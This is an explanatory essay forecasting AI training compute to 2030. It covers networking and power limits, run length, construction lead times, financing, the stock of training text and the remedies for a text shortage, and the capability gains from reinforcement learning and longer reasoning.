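Linking distant data centres adds a delay at every update. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update needs two trips. This allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With a single modern switch connecting the sites, sharing each update for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which limits a run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can add switches and fibre for much less than the chips cost, and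 the bandwidth that Epoch AI estimates is achievable by 2030 would allow at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### How long should a run last?

Developers can also get more compute out of the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

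This can't go on indefinitely, because a developer who starts a run commits to the methods and chips available that day. Suppose the release date is fixed and the developer is choosing when to start. A run of length T gets compute in proportion to T, but its methods and chips are out of date by T when it ends. If methods and chips together improve at a rate g, the result is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

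which is largest when T = 1/g. With Epoch AI's estimates of a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and 1.35-fold from cheaper chips, g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms makes waiting more attractive. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the best length would be less than six months.

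Once training runs stop getting longer, developers need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. If longer runs account for a third of fourfold yearly growth, measured on a log scale, compute would grow only about 2.5-fold a year without that contribution.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. This is a problem for the 2024 forecast, which relied on runs becoming three times as long as Llama's 72 days. With runs of Llama's length, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. That 17 gigawatts is twice the power Epoch AI expected the largest US company to have for one run. However, if runs are this short, a company that could not get more chips could still triple its training compute by running them for six months instead of two.

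### Longer construction times

As developers spend more, they have to build things that take longer to finish. Epoch AI gives these typical lead times.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
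| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since a mistake would be ruinous. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. That wait grows by about a year with each tenfold expansion. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

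This slowdown has not yet shown up in spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lead times can also be shorter than the table suggests. SpaceX's AI arm built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less.

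But developers can expand their compute faster than new capacity is built only while they can take over other capacity. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of all those sold by the end of the year. This leaves room for a few more years of rapid growth, after which the time it takes to build chip factories will constrain developers much more.

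### Paying for each tenfold increase

Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while their compute has grown fourfold, so each dollar has bought about 1.6 times as much training compute as the year before. If that continues and a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on training, its revenue growth determines how quickly its training compute can grow.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Yearly growth in training compute | Years to a tenfold increase in compute | Revenue needed by then |
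|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8-fold | 1.5 | 5.0 times as much |
| 2-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 times as much |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.6 | 2.9 times as much |
| None | 1.6-fold | 4.9 | The same |

*AI in 2030* reports that leading developers' revenues have recently grown two- to threefold a year. At that rate, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Developers would need that much, because the cluster for the largest run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion by the report's estimate. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the cost higher, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 6 gigawatts in the 2024 forecast would cost $300 billion, and the 17 gigawatts for a shorter run would cost about $840 billion. A developer could spread the cost over several years by using the same cluster to serve customers and train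 later models.

Cloud companies pay for much of this construction and rent the capacity to developers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that this spending is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up their savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

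Money could become a limit later. According to Vanguard's figures, analysts expect the cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year to 2030. If spending did stay flat, the computing power added each year would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.35-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But analysts have recently been much too cautious. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast for that year's spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion. Their flat forecast is therefore weak evidence that growth will stop, but it does show that sustained growth at the current pace would surprise investors.

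### How many years to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP?

The time it takes to reach the 2024 forecast depends on the size of today's largest runs and on how fast they grow:

years = ln(2 × 10²⁹/starting compute)/ln(yearly growth)

The table counts from the end of 2026. The last row starts from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

| Starting compute, in FLOP | Increase needed | At fourfold growth a year | At 2.5-fold growth a year |
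|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 times | 5.5 years (2032) | 8.3 years (2035) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 400 times | 4.3 years (2031) | 6.5 years (2033) |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 213 times | 3.9 years (2030) | 5.8 years (2032) |

Only the largest starting point combined with fourfold annual growth gets there by 2030. The 2.5-fold rate is how fast the world's new computing capacity is growing, and a single training run can outpace it by taking a larger share. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. If runs grow fourfold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share rises 1.6-fold a year and reaches 26% around 2030, which is also the 2024 forecast's central estimate of the largest share one run could get. Fourfold growth until 2030 is therefore possible, but it would use up most of the room for that share to increase, and training runs could not grow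 much faster than total capacity after that.

The starting point is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, when a developer doesn't give a figure for training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the hardware and how long the developer used it. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so there may have been a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could also be too high. Kaplan says outside estimates for Claude typically have been. If the estimate is three times the true figure, training compute would reach the forecast level 0.8 years later at fourfold growth a year, or 1.2 years later at 2.5-fold.

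The answer also depends on whether the starting point is the largest run or the best model. The first row of the table is closer to the compute used for some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, and the last row is closer to the most compute any developer is known to have used.

### Why a feasible run might not happen

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast estimated what would be possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. A developer with 20 million H100-equivalents could also use them to serve customers, run experiments or train several smaller models. The forecast assumed that 80% of a developer's chips would be available for training when a large run began. But according to *AI in 2030*, serving models has recently taken 60% to 80% of developers' compute. If only 30% were available for training, the company in Epoch AI's power estimate would have 3 gigawatts instead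 of 8 for its largest run.

Serving customers may well take even more compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chips that serve customers earn money immediately, while a giant training run occupies chips for months and might produce a disappointing model, as happened with GPT-4.5. Rapid progress in algorithms gives developers another reason to delay giant training runs.

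The model might also be too expensive to use. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would produce a dense model with about 41 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as Kimi K3 uses for each token. A developer would probably prefer a smaller or sparser model trained on more text. But the 41-trillion-parameter model would already need about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the largest training datasets known in 2024.

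## Will training data run out first?

On current estimates, good public text will become too scarce for compute-optimal training before developers reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers would still get some benefit from more compute, because a larger model can learn more from the same text. They can also repeat text, filter it differently or generate more. Recent experiments needed only about a fifth as much text, but they used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

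### How much text does a larger run need?

Because compute-optimal training increases model size and data in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute pays for about ten times as much of each. Data therefore grows as the square root of compute. With C = 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter,

D = √(20C/6)

| Training compute, in FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
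| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |

A thousand times the compute thus needs about 32 times the text.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 update moved the median estimate to 2028. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text several times.

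The new estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, which hold roughly 440 trillion tokens at 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues think 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, which is about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens. They also think training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. Counting those repeats, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

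They estimate an 80% chance that this stock will be used up between 2026 and 2032. If developers trained smaller, cheaper models on five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the estimated date would move to 2027.

More recent figures fit these dates. Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, notes that two models released in 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens would suit a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 29 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Training runs would reach that size in early 2029 if they grew fourfold a year, or in 2030 if they grew 2.5-fold.

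Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was more optimistic. It put the 2030 supply at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

### Larger models on the same text

When text runs out, developers can keep making models larger. This reduces the penalty for limited model size but not the penalty for limited data. If both exponents are one third, each penalty makes up half the reducible loss in compute-optimal training, so even an infinitely large model could only halve the reducible loss. With unlimited text, 64 times the compute would achieve the same reduction. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that enlarging models without adding data is worth up to two orders of magnitude of compute before progress levels off.

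The waste grows gradually as runs get larger. By the same formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 300 trillion tokens would match a compute-optimal run of about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the shortage would waste less than a third of the compute. At 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, it would waste about three quarters. The real waste would be larger, because this calculation treats repeated text as new. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the model would also be even more expensive to use, with 110 trillion parameters instead of the compute-optimal 41 trillion.

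### Why sparse models may need more text

A mixture-of-experts model's extra storage lets it use fewer active parameters, so its developer can train it on more tokens with the same compute. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that the best number of active parameters for a given amount of compute falls as models become sparser. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five compute budgets.

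Nesov estimates from Abnar and colleagues' charts that a model with one in eight experts active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. He starts from 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, the ratio Meta reported for Llama 3, so his ratio for the sparser model is 240. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. Abnar and colleagues' largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, so these estimates are a very long extrapolation.

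It also overstates how much text sparse models need. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a model with about one in 32 experts active needs roughly a seventh of the compute to match a dense model's loss at 10²² FLOP. With six times as many tokens per active parameter, it would use about the same amount of text as the dense model. Sparse models would use up the stock of text at a lower compute budget, but they would also have reached a lower loss by then.

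A sparse model trained on too little text can lose its advantage over a dense one. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens, but better after 4 billion. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that sparsity helps models recall facts, but that reasoning suffers when there are too few tokens per parameter. A developer short of text might therefore prefer a denser model.

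### Repeating text

Niklas Muennighoff and others published the first widely used scaling law for repeated text in 2023. They replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant. The first few repeats add almost as much as new text, but each later one adds less. In their experiments, training for about four passes worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text.

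In this formula, another pass never does any harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text goes up. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters on up to 16 passes. They count every token as new in the Chinchilla formula, then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form,

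penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. For a given compute budget, R × N equals C/(6U) − N, so a larger model trained for fewer passes has a smaller penalty. A more flexible version, in which each extra pass does more damage than the last, fits the data better.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Muennighoff's law predicted that 950 million parameters and 7 passes would work best, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Their own law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which gave 17.7. Muennighoff's group had advised using smaller models and more passes, and Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to constants borrowed from the Chinchilla runs. When they fitted the constants to the group's own runs, the disagreement disappeared.

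Stronger weight decay also helps, because shrinking the parameters slightly at each step makes memorization harder. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut the penalty constant by about 70%, but it made single-pass training worse.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute.

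| Method | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Best number of passes and model size, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Ever larger single models, with weight decay tuned for each size | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, averaging their predictions | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models, averaging their predictions | 3.17 |

The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the first method would need 5.2 times as much text to match the last. Only the first row is a measured loss, and the others are limits of fitted curves. However, a group of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that was actually trained did as well as the first method would with 3.75 times as much text. Averaging several models takes more compute for each prediction, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by eight others kept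 83% of the gain from averaging.

The saving was similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion, 25,000 times as many. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at frontier scale either.

Sparse models have the greatest need for extra text but tolerate repetition worst. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small dense models could repeat text eight times with little harm, while sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to show harm at four. At 32 passes, the sparse models did worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on total parameters, so activating only a few of them gives no protection. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, but no method fully matched training on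 new text.

### Looping on repeated text

Looping is another way to limit overfitting, since it adds no parameters. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and compared using more compute to enlarge a standard model with using it to add loops to a small one. They included their boundary operator in both kinds of model.

With weight decay tuned for each size, the larger standard models reached a best loss of 3.40 at 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Looped models reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute. The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest, whereas with new text it stayed between one and two. The best weight decay depended on the number of stored parameters and hardly changed with the number of loops, which supports the idea that loops add little overfitting. Adding the same depth with separate parameters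 did not beat the standard model.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of looping because every model made ten passes over its training data. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best number of passes fell from 16 to 8 as models grew, so the larger standard models might have done better with fewer. The experiment is also extremely small. Llama 4 Scout's dataset was 400,000 times larger, and GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 125 million times as much compute as the largest standard model here.

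### Better filtering

Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset, keeps only 2.4% of its 280 trillion raw tokens. Jha and colleagues found that training once on the unfiltered text gave better results than training 32 times on the filtered version. They think a moderate filter with fewer repeats would probably beat both.

Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which up to ten passes over heavily filtered text could beat one pass over a set ten times larger. They also cite a 2026 paper arguing that, with enough compute, a larger, unfiltered set is better. The best filter therefore probably becomes looser as training runs grow.

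### Synthetic text

AI systems can produce far more text than people can. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

The main objection to training on synthetic text is model collapse. A model's output contains fewer rare words, facts and styles than the text it learned from. A second model trained only on that output produces even fewer of them, and after several rounds the text becomes repetitive and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect or diminishing returns from such text.

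The objection to training on generated text is much weaker if developers also keep the original text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model clearly beat the first, and its loss matched the limit they had estimated for single models of any size. They suggest that this works like averaging the predictions of two models, which may have learned different things from the same text. This method can extract more from existing text, but it doesn't supply facts that the text lacks.

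Checking a model's output can add new information. A computer can test whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can keep only the correct answers. This has worked well in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. It is less clear how to do the same for history or legal advice, where no program can reliably check an answer.

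### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, and estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They conclude that this is not enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI thinks images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data. By the square-root rule, three times the data supports nine times the compute, which is about 1.6 years of growth at a fourfold increase per year. This calculation assumes that a token of video is as useful for training a language model as a token of text, which nobody has shown.

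Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly another quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay a shortage by about a year and a half but seriously violate users' privacy. The text is also spread across competing companies, and much of it is probably low quality.

### Is training limited by steps rather than text?

Liu and Gore question whether unique text is the real limit. Their softmax theory ties the loss to the number of training steps. Because each step normally uses new text, the loss can seem to depend on the amount of text instead. They argue that once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could keep lowering the loss by taking more steps, possibly on the same text.

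The success of the first few repeats fits this idea, and so does another experiment by Kim and colleagues, who trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Using smaller batches, which means more steps on the same text, raised its average score on three maths tests from 30.6% to 34.5%.

But their main experiment shows that unique text can also be a limit. With 200 million tokens, they estimate that even unlimited compute would leave the loss at 3.17, while their curves for unlimited text level off at about 1.9. Liu and Gore could reply that 200 million tokens are too few, but they don't give a minimum, so small experiments can't refute their claim. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, because rereading the same sample doesn't reduce the noise that hides weak correlations.

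To test the claim, researchers could train the same model for the same number of steps on, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion unique tokens, repeating the smaller sets to make up the difference. They would need to tune weight decay for each set to keep avoidable overfitting from distorting the results. If steps are the limit, all four losses should be nearly equal, and larger datasets should tolerate at least as many repeats. If unique text is the limit, the loss should rise as the set shrinks. Liu and Gore also propose measuring how much each token helps at different batch sizes and learning rates. By their theory, two runs with the same training time, measured in steps weighted by the learning rate, should reach about the same loss even if one used much less text.

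Average loss could still hide a shortage of data. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that some things may appear only once in every hundred billion tokens. A model trained repeatedly on a smaller dataset could match the average loss of one trained on more data and still never encounter many of them, so researchers should measure rare knowledge separately.

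## Can capability keep rising if pretraining slows?

Capability can rise considerably without better pretraining. OpenAI's mainstream models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, yet they became far better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning (RL) and letting models reason for longer before they answer. Both methods also have diminishing returns, and their gains are clearest on problems where a computer can check the answer.

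### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot or very little

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 100 decides whether a program works, and a new model gives the right choice a probability of 61% instead of 37%. The loss on those tokens falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.005. If the program has ten such tokens, the chance of getting them all right rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150. The average could fall by the same 0.005 if a model got slightly better at guessing between "big" and "large", a change no user would notice.

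Test scores don't rise evenly either. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, accuracy followed

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy after a correction for lucky guesses, C is training compute, and A and α depend on the benchmark. Each time compute grows enough to halve the right-hand side, accuracy becomes the square root of what it was. A model that started at 1% would go to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The same multiple of compute is therefore worth 9 points at first, about 25 in the middle and 12 at the end.

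Krajewski and colleagues tested this formula by fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecasting the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They argue that predicting accuracy directly from compute works better than predicting the loss first and converting it into accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound.

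These forecasts are good, but they don't extend very far. At fourfold growth a year, 6.7 times the compute is less than 18 months of scaling, and the largest run used less than 1/20,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI forecast further ahead, predicting GPT-4's average result on a coding test from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Even then, some individual problems got harder for larger models before they got easier. All of these forecasts cover only pretraining, so they can't predict how much RL will add.

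### Are the returns to scaling poor?

Toby Ord thinks the famous charts of scaling laws make the returns to compute look better than they are. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he writes that their two logarithmic axes make a model's inaccuracy appear to fall steadily to very low levels. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That figure follows from the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰, or about a million. Ord accepts that developers have managed one such halving, but he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

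With an exponent of one sixth, halving only the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. That is much less than a million times, but it is still a large increase for an improvement that might be hard to notice in a short conversation.

Sinha and colleagues reply in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Long tasks have many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can finish half the time therefore has

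n = ln 2/(−ln p) ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

steps, and halving the error per step doubles the length. The table works through an example. Its last column assumes that the error per step falls with the one-sixth power of compute, as reducible loss does, although nobody has shown that it does.

| Accuracy per step | Longest task finished half the time | Chance of finishing a 500-step task | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
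| 99% | 69 steps | 0.7% | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 8% | 64 times |
| 99.75% | 277 steps | 29% | 4,096 times |
| 99.875% | 554 steps | 54% | about 262,000 times |

The best model here would beat the worst by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but on the 500-step task the worst would almost certainly fail while the best would succeed more than half the time. The last column still supports Ord, because every doubling of task length takes 64 times as much compute. Long tasks make each improvement more valuable, but they don't reduce the compute needed to achieve it.

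Ord uses nearly the same model of long tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes his proposal that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. The value of longer tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the customer can easily check the result and try again.

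A constant error rate is too simple an assumption for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong, and accuracy per step still fell as tasks got longer. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the text. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did.

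### Different capability at the same loss

Kaplan's December 2026 comparisons show how much capability can change while loss stays constant. Faisal reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post, has the same figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on each company's own scale | Capability score |
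|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months at the same loss.

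GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3 despite its lower loss. But it scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which also answers without reasoning at length first. So better pretraining did help, although some of the 10 points may come from OpenAI's improvements to later stages of training. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of capability but doesn't set a maximum.

The scores are not directly comparable with the public ones in earlier sections, because Anthropic took Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. That may be why GPT-4o has 127 here and 130 on the public index. A company that chooses its own benchmarks could also favour skills it has worked on. This is less of a concern for the OpenAI models, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to inflate o3's score.

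In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, when the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed was not matched by a jump in broad capability indices. In a research note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers suggest that capability depends on the quality of the base model and on how well the model uses additional output tokens. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Progress in using tokens could have raised the scores while loss was flat, and might have slowed when loss began to fall. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

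### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

In the usual form of RL for reasoning, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, models learn habits such as checking their work and abandoning a failing approach, which require more tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once, and it can use each intermediate result in the next step.

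Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines for four measures of capability. On three of them, one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models fit best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because developers adopted both within a few months of each other.

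The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted in RL. The WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress in other kinds of work may have sped up much less.

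### The scaling curve for reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss follows a power law, while success in RL seems to follow an S-shaped curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of problems solved, R, against RL compute, C, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The researchers measured success on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and found this curve more stable than a power law.

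Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours. It would solve 40% of the problems after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 90,000. A further elevenfold increase, to 990,000 GPU-hours, would raise that only to 59.6%.

The ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, so a developer can raise it by changing any of these. A larger base model seems to help most. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, reports that a mixture-of-experts model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter dense model with a sixth of the RL compute. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which is very little by frontier developers' standards.

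A plateau is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only at the end of training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. The fits predicted results reliably for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but for a frontier run, the choice between the two could determine whether another tenfold increase in compute is worth the money.

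While RL was a small part of training, developers could expand it without buying more chips. Moving from 1% of training compute to 50%, for example, is a 50-fold increase. After that, RL can grow only as fast as total training compute, which is limited by chips and power. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain from raising RL's share of compute.

### What does longer reasoning cost?

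RL is a one-off expense, but a developer or customer pays for long reasoning on every task. Charts of the benefits of long reasoning usually put cost on a logarithmic axis, which Ord considers highly misleading. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of, say, 10 points costs ten times as much as the last. Ord gives the example of a puzzle that an early version of o3 solved at great expense, which he thinks a person on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, would have solved for less than $5.

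The other way to spend compute on an answer is to make many attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate on a coding test fell as a power law in the number of attempts, with a larger exponent for models with more training compute. Better pretraining therefore also makes extra attempts more useful. However, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed, and outside programming and mathematics it is often hard to tell which attempt is correct.

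*Listen to the posts* sets out Ord's larger concern, that the cost of running agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If task length doubled every six months and cost doubled every four, then after two years tasks would be 16 times as long and cost 64 times as much. The agent would be four times as expensive for each hour of human work it replaced. The most capable systems would keep setting records for task length while becoming worse value than a person.

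Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view, and a commenter there proposes testing this directly by comparing the two doubling times. Even if cost did grow faster for record-setting runs, the price of any given level of capability falls as models become more efficient. High costs are also less of an obstacle when one success is very valuable. For example, a company might pay $100,000 for a new drug candidate or the solution to a research problem.

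### Does reinforcement learning only bring out existing abilities?

Pachocki sees modern AI as mostly a way of using what pretraining creates, which suggests that RL adds few new abilities. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model reach it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task. If they are right, RL on an unchanged base model will eventually run out of abilities to uncover.

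Yang Yue and others published the best-known evidence for this in April 2025. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. RL had apparently made the models more reliable at what they could already do and narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

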